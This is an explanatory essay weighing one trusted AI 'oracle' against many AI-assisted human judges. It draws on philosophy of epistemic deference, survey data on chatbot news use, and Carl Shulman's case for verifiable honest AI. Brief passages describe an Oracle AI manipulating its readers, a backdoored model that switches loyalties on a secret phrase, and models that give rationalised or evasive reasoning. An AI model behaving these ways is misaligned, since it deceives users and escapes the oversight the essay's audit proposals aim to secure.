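# One trusted AI source or many AI-assisted judges: how AI should inform a society's decisions

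## Two ways AI could inform a society's decisions

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the most widely used, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but they also ask about vaccines, court cases and candidates, and they act on the answers as patients, jurors and voters.

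Researchers and technologists disagree about how AI should inform a society's decisions. Some think one or a few very capable systems should become an authority that people of all camps consult and trust, as they now trust a weather service. Others think AI should strengthen many separate people and institutions (newspapers, courts, universities, town councils) that keep judging for themselves and correcting one another. For example, residents of a town deciding whether to add fluoride to its drinking water could ask a system they all trust and adopt its answer. Or they could use AI to find the studies and test the claims in the campaign leaflets, and then vote.

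### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The function takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, engineers run the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which would reach zero only if the model gave a probability of 1 to every token that actually came next.

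Getting better at this requires something like knowledge. A model cannot reliably continue the phrase "fluoride protects teeth by" unless its parameters contain some information about dentistry. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call this parametric knowledge, meaning information about the world that the model stores in its parameters during the first stage and that a question can later draw out. Nobody can read what the model knows about fluoride directly from its parameters.

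At this point the model only continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. So the provider (the company or government that trains, configures or serves the system) trains it further. Staff write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Then the model produces many answers, human raters or other programs score them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how cautious it sounds and whether it will take a side on fluoride.

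The provider can also influence the model's answers after training, through a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the provider's software inserts before the user's question and that users normally do not see. It may contain today's date, the tone to adopt or rules for political topics. Rewriting it takes minutes, whereas retraining a large model can take weeks or longer.

Many chatbots also retrieve web pages. For the fluoride question, the model might produce a search query, and the software around it would run the search, fetch a handful of pages and add passages from them to the model's input. Retrieval lets an answer include last week's news and links, but the answer then depends on which pages the search returned, and the model can still misstate what they contain. The model writes the answer one token at a time, based on the system prompt, the earlier conversation,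 the retrieved passages and the question. Because the software usually picks each token with a little randomness, two residents who ask the same question may get different wording and, occasionally, a different conclusion.

A search engine without AI features gives someone asking about fluoridation a list of sources, such as a health agency, a dental association, a newspaper and a group that campaigns against it. The ranking steers the reader, and many people never look past the first few entries, but the list names each source separately, so anyone can see that they disagree. A chatbot does most of the choosing and weighing before the reader sees anything. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, describe this as the collapse of search, filtering, synthesis and presentation into a single interface. They worry about its effect on what psychologists call source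 monitoring, the habit of keeping track of who made a claim and how that person would know. This is harder to do when the whole answer is written in the same tone, because a finding from a large trial and a remark from a blog can read exactly alike.

Links help only if people follow them. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, reports survey results from 27 national markets. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These figures exaggerate the gap, because only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, so 4% is a bit under half of the users. The figures are also self-reported and may overstate how often people click through. Those who do click through from a chatbot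 are less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or find out about its source. The most common way people use chatbots for news is to ask follow-up questions, which a list of links does not allow.

### Two questions inside one dispute

An AI oracle is an AI system that people consult for an answer and whose answer they tend to accept as settled. A tool for distributed judgment is an AI system that gives people evidence, checks or a procedure and leaves the conclusion to them. If people ask whether their town should add fluoride to its water, an oracle returns "yes, the town should do it", perhaps with reasons. A tool might return the main studies with their sample sizes, or mark the sentences in a leaflet that have no source, without recommending a decision.

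Whether a chatbot is an oracle depends partly on what people do with its answer, so the same chatbot can be an oracle for one person and a tool for another. American voters use chatbots in both ways. According to Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?*, a newsletter on the centre's surveys, 8% of Americans are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of these people want facts about candidates or fact checks, and smaller shares want suggestions on how to make their choice. The distinction is one of degree, because a fact check is itself a verdict on a small point, and a system that only supplies material still has to select it. It matters most at the last step, when somebody judges whether the town should add the fluoride.

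The number of independent providers is a separate question from whether people accept AI verdicts, but arguments about AI and public knowledge often conflate the two. A critic of "the AI oracle" may object to everyone depending on one company, to people accepting verdicts, or to both. Separating the two questions gives four possible arrangements.

| | The system returns a verdict | The system returns material for judgment |
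|---|---|---|
| One provider | One shared oracle: the whole town asks the same chatbot and adopts its answer | One shared tool: the whole town uses the same software to lay out evidence or opinions, then votes |
| Many providers | Many personal oracles: each resident accepts the answer of an assistant of their own | Many tools: residents, newspapers and the council check claims with different systems and compare results |

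Each of the four has a rough counterpart in the world. On the social network X, users tag the chatbot Grok under a disputed post to ask whether it is true, and everyone who reads the thread sees the same reply. When readers take that reply as final, Grok comes close to being one shared oracle. We get many personal oracles when people settle questions with whichever assistant they happen to use, increasingly one that remembers their earlier conversations. An example of one shared tool is Polis, open-source software that civic volunteers and officials in Taiwan have used for public consultations. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people by voting pattern and shows which statements win support in every group, leaving people to decide what to do about the results.

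The arrangement with many tools exists mostly as designs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools that would show other users' notes on any misleading content online, automatically highlight persuasive but misleading language, record how often a speaker has been right, and trace any claim to its origin in a few clicks. People could also compare AI systems on tests of honesty and similar virtues.

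Evidence against one cell of the table is not necessarily evidence against its neighbours. The fear that a single company could slant everybody's answers is a reason to want more providers, but few people would weigh the evidence in a town where everyone had a personal oracle. The fear that people will stop thinking for themselves is a reason to want tools, but a company that supplied the only tool would still choose which studies the town saw.

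### Where the two visions come from

The idea of an AI "oracle" entered the discussion as a safety measure. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were concerned with a future system far more intelligent than people, which could do great damage if its goals were even slightly wrong. Their Oracle AI would act in the world only by answering questions. They examined ways to confine it and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, partly because it could influence the people who read its answers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the political worry that even an oracle that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever operated it.

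The 2012 idea defines an oracle by what the system can do, with little about whether a public should believe it. Today's chatbots are not Oracle AIs in that sense, because many can also carry out tasks. C5N's *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports from a Reuters Institute survey that 14% of respondents in nine countries had used such an AI agent for a real task in the previous week. But the picture of one superior system facing its questioners has carried over into the present dispute.

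The plural alternative began as an attack on that picture. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Glen Weyl and three co-authors criticised the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform people in one field after another. They argued that it wrongly treats intelligence as something a single machine has, when intelligence is social and arises between people, and that pursuing the vision would concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. They wanted researchers and funders to turn to technologies that help people cooperate, and gave Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as examples that already worked. Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, developed the programme with many contributors in *Plurality* (2024), a book about technology for collaboration across social differences.

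*How AI Fails Us* objects both to a single centre and to the replacement of human judgment, which may be one reason later writers so often treat the two together. Gutoreva and colleagues do much the same when they contrast an "AI oracle" paradigm that centralises knowledge with a pluralism in which people combine AI's contributions with their own expertise and experience. Forethought is less sure that tools are the safe option, and warns that people may come to trust an early, imperfect tool so much that a better one cannot replace it.

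### Who asks chatbots, and who supplies them

When these ideas took shape, hardly anyone consulted an AI. The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is OpenAI's own count. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave it on stage on 29 September 2026 and applied it to ChatGPT alone. On 28 July, The Information had reported that ChatGPT was still approaching 1 billion, so either use grew very fast over the summer or the two figures count somewhat different things. Around a billion is a safe estimate, but 1.2 billion is less certain.

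Surveys give a better idea of what people do with chatbots. The latest, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov surveyed 18,921 people online in August and September, according to *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% now use a generative AI system at least once a week. The share was 34% in 2025, and the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 18% for 2024. Daily use rose from 7% to 28% in two years. An online panel overstates these shares for whole populations because it misses people who are offline, but this is very unlikely to explain the rise.

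Looking for information has become the most common use of AI. Santamato (2026) reports in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* that the share of people who use AI for this each week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The most common specific tasks are researching a topic (24%) and asking for advice (20%), which suggests that similar numbers of people want material and verdicts.

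People use AI much less for news. ECO reports that 8% of people across the nine countries had used it for news in the previous week. The figure was 12% in the United States, about the same as CNN's online reach. The Reuters Institute (2026) also runs a larger yearly survey, with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets, which found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. Much of that growth came from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and Press Gazette notes that the same survey found no rise in Britain or the United States. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, so AI is not yet anything like a shared oracle for current affairs.

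Of the people who use AI for news, 72% say they trust the answers they get. In the larger survey, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Neither figure shows that using a chatbot creates trust, because people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them for news.

All this comes from a few companies. C5N gives weekly use in the six countries as 34% for ChatGPT, 24% for Google's Gemini, 11% for Microsoft's Copilot and 7% for Anthropic's Claude, with some people using more than one. A year earlier the figures were 22%, 11%, 6% and 1%, so ChatGPT has gone from twice Gemini's use to about 1.4 times. There are fewer independent sources than brands, since Microsoft has built much of Copilot on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People with the equipment and skill to run them can also choose open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

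Measured by time, the market looks far more concentrated. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. In the same sentence, OpenAI also claimed four times as much as the next largest app. This calls for some caution, because both comparisons can be true only if that one rival accounts for nearly all the remaining time. The figures also leave out AI that people encounter without opening a chatbot. In the nine-country survey, 57% had come across AI in a search engine during the previous week, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news. Most of these people had not set out to consult an AI, and the search company or publisher had chosen the system for them.

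## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI

Most people cannot check most of what they believe. A resident who thinks fluoride protects teeth has probably never read a trial, and a dentist who has read several trusted the statistics in them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can still be rational. In his view, you have good reason to believe something if you have good reason to think that others do, even if you could not follow their reasons. He concluded that it is sometimes rational for a layperson to refuse to think for herself.

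Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority when it is so much better placed than you to answer a question that you have reason to adopt its belief. You defer to a source when you adopt its answer because the source gave it, without weighing the question yourself. Hardwig was thinking of human experts, and philosophers have since argued about what a layperson should do with her own opinion once she has found an expert.

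### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Suppose you think a mole on your arm is harmless and a dermatologist disagrees. According to a view called preemption, the dermatologist's opinion should replace yours. You still have your own reasons, but you stop counting them. The view comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and Linda Zagzebski extended it from politics to belief. She compares it to a driver who accepts the authority of the law and so stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) describes preemption in order to attack it.

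The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70 correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated. You will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on 27 of them and you on 7. If you always defer, you get 90 right. If you stick to your own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you get 80. Raz argues that if you give the authority extra weight but don't fully defer, your error rate will stay above the authority's.

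Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light otherwise, and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else we know. Her central objection to preemption is that it leaves us no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. For example, a churchgoer who regards her pastor as a moral authority might hear from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to find the claim outrageous.

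Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can end someone's authority. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you should trust your own belief about pills more than your belief in the doctor. Lackey answers that you can reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against what you already knew. Zagzebski's reply also does little to help members of a cult, whose background beliefs come from the same community as the authority.

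She also points out that some policies beat constant deference, such as deferring except when you know that the authority is wrong. In the example above, if you could recognise 4 of the 7 questions on which only you are right, and deferred on all the others, you would get 94. But people often feel sure when they are mistaken. Overriding the authority improves your score only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where you override it, and in an ordinary disagreement the authority is almost four times as likely as you to be right. So Lackey is right that strict preemption discards useful knowledge, but Raz's argument shows how reliable that knowledge has to be. *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, a chapter on public distrust of experts, attributes that distrust partly to the ideal that everyone should use their own critical thinking without restriction.

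Lackey also expects more from an expert than true answers. In one of her cases, an oncologist relies on a competent colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the scans and could not answer questions about them. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because experts must be able to respond to challenges.

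Lackey suggests that laypeople who cannot tell which advisor is right can still judge advisors partly by how clearly they explain and how receptive they are to concerns. In a human expert, these qualities may at least go along with knowledge. A chatbot will explain anything at any length, and it shows both qualities whether or not its answer is correct. Marchal and colleagues note that models can write logical, authoritative-sounding text even when they are making things up.

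### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no usable opinions in a field could justifiably trust one expert over a rival. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

It is hard for a novice to choose between two experts by their arguments, because she usually cannot assess the premises. She may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none. Goldman accepts this as some sign of greater expertise, but he warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching. The same caution applies to a chatbot that answers every objection within seconds.

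Agreement between experts adds evidence only when they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is nine times as likely to call fluoridation safe when it is safe as when it isn't. If the expert calls it safe, the odds that it is safe go up by a factor of 9. If a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent agrees, the factor rises to 81. If the second person is a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes, the factor stays at 9, because he would have agreed with the first expert either way.

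On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice therefore has good reason to ask who paid, although the difference does not prove that anybody lied, since companies may sponsor research on their more promising drugs.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Novices who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who cannot diagnose a broken air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. Once a few experts have passed such tests, novices can extend some trust to the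 people those experts train or vouch for.

### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this debate to AI. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, by which someone is an authority for you in a field if you correctly believe that they are able and prepared to use their substantially better position in that field to help you reach a goal such as true belief. Lange calls an AI system that plays this role an artificial epistemic authority. He thinks some systems may qualify, because he cares more about whether a source is reliable and well placed than about whether it has beliefs or intends to communicate them.

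Lange then considers AI preemptionism, the view that a user should let the output of such a system replace her own reasons for or against a claim. The view has some appeal because a narrow system does not get tired, and developers can improve it much faster than a person acquires expertise. Lange adds that AI works without social or economic pressures, but this is hard to accept for a commercial chatbot, because its provider faces many such pressures.

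Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks three known objections to preemption get worse when the authority is an AI:

- Authorities are fallible and can miss something that a layperson knows. Users see an AI's strong results but not its workings, so they may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- Preemption can trap people in a community with bad standards. An AI that also shapes what its users read could do this without their noticing, and it gives none of the signs, such as hesitation, that might warn them about a human authority.
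- People who set aside their own reasons may get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained verdict from an image-reading system ends up with a diagnosis that she cannot connect to the rest of her medical knowledge.

These arguments are based on how AI systems work, not on measurements of how users behave, and they fit a system that reads scans better than a chatbot. Chatbots give reasons and often hedge. But Marchal and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down may be a rationalisation rather than a record of how it reached the answer. They also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can make people rely on a system too much. The study predates today's chatbots, so the effect may be larger or smaller now, but it is a reason not to count on explanations alone to protect users from wrong advice.

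Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view. The AI's output becomes one reason among the user's others, though often a heavy one. In practice, the user defers to a recognised artificial authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has shown its reliability.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
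- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A patient who knows about an old injury that nobody entered into the system would meet the last condition. She could tell the system about it and ask again, or weigh it against the verdict herself.

When none of the conditions holds, Lange's user and Zagzebski's do the same thing, but Lange's user has to keep her own reasons in mind so that she notices when a condition applies. Lange thinks this also helps experts keep their skills. Noticing when a condition applies is hard for a layperson, who may be unable to tell what the system has considered. Lange accepts that his account is demanding and that few current systems would qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks and some way for users to spot failures. A general chatbot answering questions about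 fluoride probably doesn't come close to meeting these requirements, but Lange thinks narrow medical imaging systems do after rigorous clinical validation.

Some philosophers think we should assess the person and the AI together rather than the AI alone. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who successfully makes such a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. The three allow AI itself only weak authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it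 may be partly a scientific instrument and partly an expert. If the hybrid view is right, a patient should want to know how accurate the radiologist and the software are as a team, which the software's own score doesn't measure.

Marchal and colleagues also leave aside whether AI has real beliefs, and ask what a system would have to do to deserve trust. They set three conditions:

- Competence, which includes separating established fact from opinion and speculation, explaining why a debate exists, and keeping up with change. A system that learns of a new pope should also update its account of the Church's views.
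- Falsifiability, which means that the system sets out its evidence and states what would overturn its conclusion, so that others can prove it wrong.
- Epistemic virtue, which covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge, and readiness to revise a belief.

Current models meet these conditions only in part. They tend to be overconfident and often misjudge which questions they can answer correctly. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before an AI works autonomously in fields like medicine and law.

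### Four questions, from the weather to morality

Weather forecasts are the easiest case. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain on 365 days, it should rain on about 70% of them. If the days are independent, luck would typically move the result by only about 2.4 percentage points, so people can soon identify a bad forecaster without understanding its model. On any of these views, users should normally adopt the system's forecast, although on Lange's view they may still check the weather themselves.

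Medical diagnoses can be checked, but more slowly. A biopsy or the later course of the disease often shows whether a diagnosis was right. One recovery is little evidence, because many patients get better anyway, so testers need to compare large groups. If they score an AI against doctors' readings of the same scans, they measure its agreement with doctors, who may be wrong. Where good tests exist, deferring on the diagnosis is reasonable unless the patient has relevant information that the system lacks. The decision to operate is different because it also depends on how the patient values a longer life against the risks and side effects.

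A forecast of a war is much harder to judge. If there are only ten forecasts at 70%, not 365, luck would typically move the share that come true by about 14 percentage points, and few forecasters make even ten comparable forecasts about wars. A single forecast of a 20% chance is compatible with both war and peace. If a government acts on the warning and prevents the war, a good forecast may look like a bad one. A good record on elections and ceasefires is some evidence that an AI can forecast wars, but a cabinet would be wise to treat the AI as an advisor and ask what evidence would change its estimate.

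No later event settles a moral question, such as whether a town may add fluoride to everyone's water when some residents object. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that we have no independent check for moral expertise. Deference can still make sense sometimes. Lackey describes someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. It seems she would do better to take the colleague's word than to combine it with her own unreliable impressions. But she presumably learned that the colleague is excellent by thinking about the colleague's earlier judgments and coming to agree with them, so she relied on her own moral sense to choose the authority. Someone with worse values could choose a worse authority in the same way.

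### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A provider may hope that people who have seen its chatbot do well on chemistry and coding will also trust it on politics and ethics. The best argument for such trust is Goldman's point about training, that it is reasonable to extend trust from checked answers to unchecked ones when the same information and methods produce both. For example, the calculations that correctly predict next year's eclipse also predict the one in 2130.

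A chatbot uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, but it may have learned quite different things from different parts of its training. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a known result, but a moral question has no such result, so human raters or another model must score the answers. Marchal and colleagues describe a method that developers use when no program can verify an answer, in which a second model scores the answer against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). High scores then show that the answers fit the rubric, but even a perfect record in mathematics is very weak evidence that whoever wrote the rubric was right about ethics.

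The opposing argument is that some reasoning skills are general. A model that has learned to weigh evidence and notice contradictions in many checkable fields will probably do some of this elsewhere. This is plausible, and testers can partly measure it by asking the model questions whose answers will only be known later, then seeing how quickly its accuracy falls as the questions get further from its training. Such tests would widen the range in which deference is reasonable, possibly by a lot, but they would not cover purely moral questions.

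Marchal and colleagues suggest that where AI comes to understand more than people do, evaluators should judge whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent instead of judging the answer. This would catch careless arguments, but a consistent argument can start from a false premise, and the reasoning an AI shows may not be what produced its answer. A track record therefore supports deference on questions of the same kind and some trust on nearby ones. On moral questions, it supports at most listening to the AI as one would to a well-read advisor.

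### When everyone defers

In the earlier example, a person who always defers to the AI gets 90 answers right instead of 70. If everyone in town does the same, they all get the same ten questions wrong. Any one resident judging alone would have gotten seven of those ten right, but when everyone defers, nobody forms the opinions that would have exposed the mistakes.

Lange's conditions also become harder to apply. If everyone consults the same source, no comparably reliable one will disagree with it, and people who have stopped gathering evidence are less likely to notice recurring errors. The town's agreement with the AI is no further evidence that the AI is right, just as the disciple's agreement is no further evidence that the expert is right. Checking takes time and effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so residents may check too little even if each of them reasons well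 about her own case.

People can keep some independent judgment without giving up the benefits of deference. A radiologist could write down her own reading of a scan before she sees the software's, then follow the software if it has the better record. Her patient gets the more reliable diagnosis, and the hospital collects a list of disagreements it can later use to check both the radiologist and the software.

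## The case for one trusted AI source that opponents share

A source that all sides trust would pass its mistakes on to all of them, but it might also end arguments over facts that opponents would otherwise never settle. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made a detailed case for this in July 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He was talking about future systems far more capable than the chatbots of the time. Over more than two hours, he relied on five premises:

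1. Many questions that people fight over have factual answers, even if the best answer is only a probability.
2. Advanced AI can find these answers, or at least get much closer to them than people do now.
3. People outside the company that built the AI can verify that it is honest.
4. Enough people heed it.
5. People who agree on the facts act differently.

If the fourth premise holds without the third, people may end up worse informed than before, because they would be heeding an AI that nobody has verified.

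### How AI advice might have changed the pandemic

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Researchers had warned about coronaviruses for years, and he thinks the risk alone justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, perhaps $100 billion. Some of this money would have paid for sensors and surveillance networks that could have identified the new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

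Local officials there may have had reasons to play down the outbreak, since a panic could have ended their careers. In Shulman's alternative history, they follow an honest AI's advice and cite that advice if their superiors complain. The national leadership's own AI warns that an uncontrolled outbreak could cost trillions and damage the party.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own COVID-19 test while, according to Shulman, keeping others from testing. An AI that the president trusted could have explained the harm the delay was doing and advised him to overrule the agency. Through Operation Warp Speed, the government later paid companies to mass-produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. He believes politicians held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of buying a useless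 vaccine, and that they could have deflected the blame by citing the AI's advice.

Public advice would also put pressure on politicians. If everyone knows what "HonestGPT" (his name for the imagined system) recommended, a politician who ignores it and turns out to be wrong looks much worse to voters.

Much of this story doesn't need a shared source. A president could use a private AI advisor to find the delays in vaccine trials even if his opponents distrusted it, and Shulman imagines him doing so to improve his chances of re-election. Only the parts about blame and public pressure require other people to believe the AI too. The example is therefore a better argument for good AI advice in general than for a shared source. Being able to cite the AI would also protect officials who followed bad advice, so they would have less reason to question it.

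### Whether AI can answer contested questions

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that even the most intelligent system could not learn some social facts without experiments that may be impossible to run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there must be something to know. We also understand disease and the economy better than we did 200 years ago, and AI would allow vastly more effort to go into these questions.

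This makes progress likely, but we can't tell from it how much to expect. One limit, which Shulman himself points out, is that an AI can learn from millions of games of Go but from only one history of the world economy. Even records of a million workers contain little independent evidence about recessions, because a recession hits many workers at once. He expects AI to do much better than today's macroeconomists, but much worse than it could with data from billions of planets.

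His argument can hold even when there is a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, but one party treats it as certain and the other as impossible. An AI that reliably answered "70%" would improve the debate even though it couldn't say which party was right.

Disputes over values are harder to settle, but Shulman points out that they often contain factual claims. He gives the example of people who argued that women should be barred from a profession because women did not want to enter it. AI could expose bad arguments of this kind, though the moral part of the dispute would remain.

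Shulman hopes to go further, by finding rules of reasoning that work on checkable questions and applying them to the rest. He takes encouragement from Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study on the basis of its plan, before anyone knows the results. By his account, only about half of ordinary studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas Registered Reports replicate about as often as they should. Researchers could test AI reasoning rules in a similar spirit, for instance by giving a system only the evidence available in 1900 and seeing whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive, but like a chatbot's record in mathematics, it would be weak evidence about ethics.​

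### How opponents could check the answers

Verification is probably the hardest part. Shulman suggests that computer scientists on the left and the right each take an existing model or build their own, then train it to make accurate predictions. They would then use interpretability techniques, methods for working out what a model's internal numbers mean, to find what the model represents as true. If the two sides get the same answers, even a voter who understands none of the technology can see that people with opposite interests reached the same result. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions, who agree about when the dinosaurs lived although their creation stories conflict.

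Shulman expects AI systems built by rival factions to converge, so opponents would share an answer rather than one central system. He calls that answer a Schelling point, an option people settle on without arranging it because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. With several systems instead of one, a slant can show up as a disagreement between them. But all the factions in his picture follow the same recipe, so if it has a flaw, they may agree on a wrong answer.

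Shulman acknowledges that someone could train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase and then switch loyalties. At the time of the interview, he thought this was very difficult to rule out. A country ahead in AI may also refuse to hand over its best model for inspection, because the model is its main bargaining advantage. As a partial solution, he proposes having the weaker side's AI cross-examine the stronger side's, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Most voters could not interpret a model's parameters even if they had them, so he wants each faction to have people it trusts among the builders or auditors.

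Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution that they trust to verify claims about AI (*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Forethought, 2024). Institutions with different political affiliations could all audit one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge. He also wants a government agency, non-partisan in practice as well as in name, that would use AI to inform decisions or review how the rest of the government uses it.

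Finnveden's independent evaluators would publish several kinds of results:

- how many of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false
- whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive when a question touches on politics or its developer's business
- whether people answer factual questions better or worse after discussing the topic with it

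The last of these could catch an AI that misleads people with a selection of true statements, which a sentence-by-sentence fact check would miss.

If an auditor who would gain from finding a slant reports that there is none, that is better evidence than the provider's own assurance. But a party's supporters may disown their auditor when the AI gives an unwelcome answer. Finnveden notes that people may be keener to invest in a method before they learn that it contradicts them. This suggests that rival parties should agree on the audit, and the standard for passing it, before they see any answers.

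### Who has to listen, and what they do next

Wiblin also doubted that an excellent record would be enough to make people trust an AI, given what they already believe. Shulman first replied that people in power, such as a president or a party leadership, can have an AI that their own allies have built or checked, and can act on its advice without convincing anyone else.

As for the public, Shulman says that 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they voted according to such advice. If those voters would otherwise split evenly between two parties but all vote for the same party on an AI's advice, the margin changes by five percentage points, which is enough to decide many elections. This assumes that the AIs they consult agree. If half of them use an AI that favours one party and half use an AI that favours the other, the effect disappears. Shulman acknowledges that some voters may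 also prefer an AI that flatters their side.

Another objection is that politics is a contest for power. Wiblin suggested that, before the 2020 election, the Democrats might have asked their own AI how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that many politicians, activists and voters would find this horrible, and that sabotage helps a party only when the public blames the wrong people. Voters would be harder to fool if they could ask an AI which party had caused a failure.

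This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that voters already ask the AI and believe it. It also doesn't cover conflicts in which nobody is mistaken, such as when two towns agree on how much water a river carries but each want most of it.

### Why a shared signal has value of its own

A shared source may still help the two towns. Part of its value comes from common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Voters who each learn privately that the mayor ignored a flood warning may keep quiet because they think nobody else has noticed. But if the warning came from a public source that everybody consults, each voter can expect the others to know and care. Shulman's point about politicians who ignore HonestGPT depends on this common knowledge.

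The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that a trusted mediator can also help people whose interests conflict. Suppose that each town can give way over the river or hold firm, with these payoffs (town A's first):

| | Town B gives way | Town B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Town A gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Town A holds firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both towns do fairly well if both give way, but each is then tempted to hold firm and get 7. Without a mediator, there are three equilibria, where neither town can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In two of them, one town always gives way and the other always holds firm. In the third, both choose at random. If town B gives way with probability p, town A expects 6p + 2(1 − p) from giving way and 7p from holding firm. These are equal when p = 2/3. Each town then gets an average of 14/3, or about 4.67, and one time in nine both hold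 firm and get nothing.

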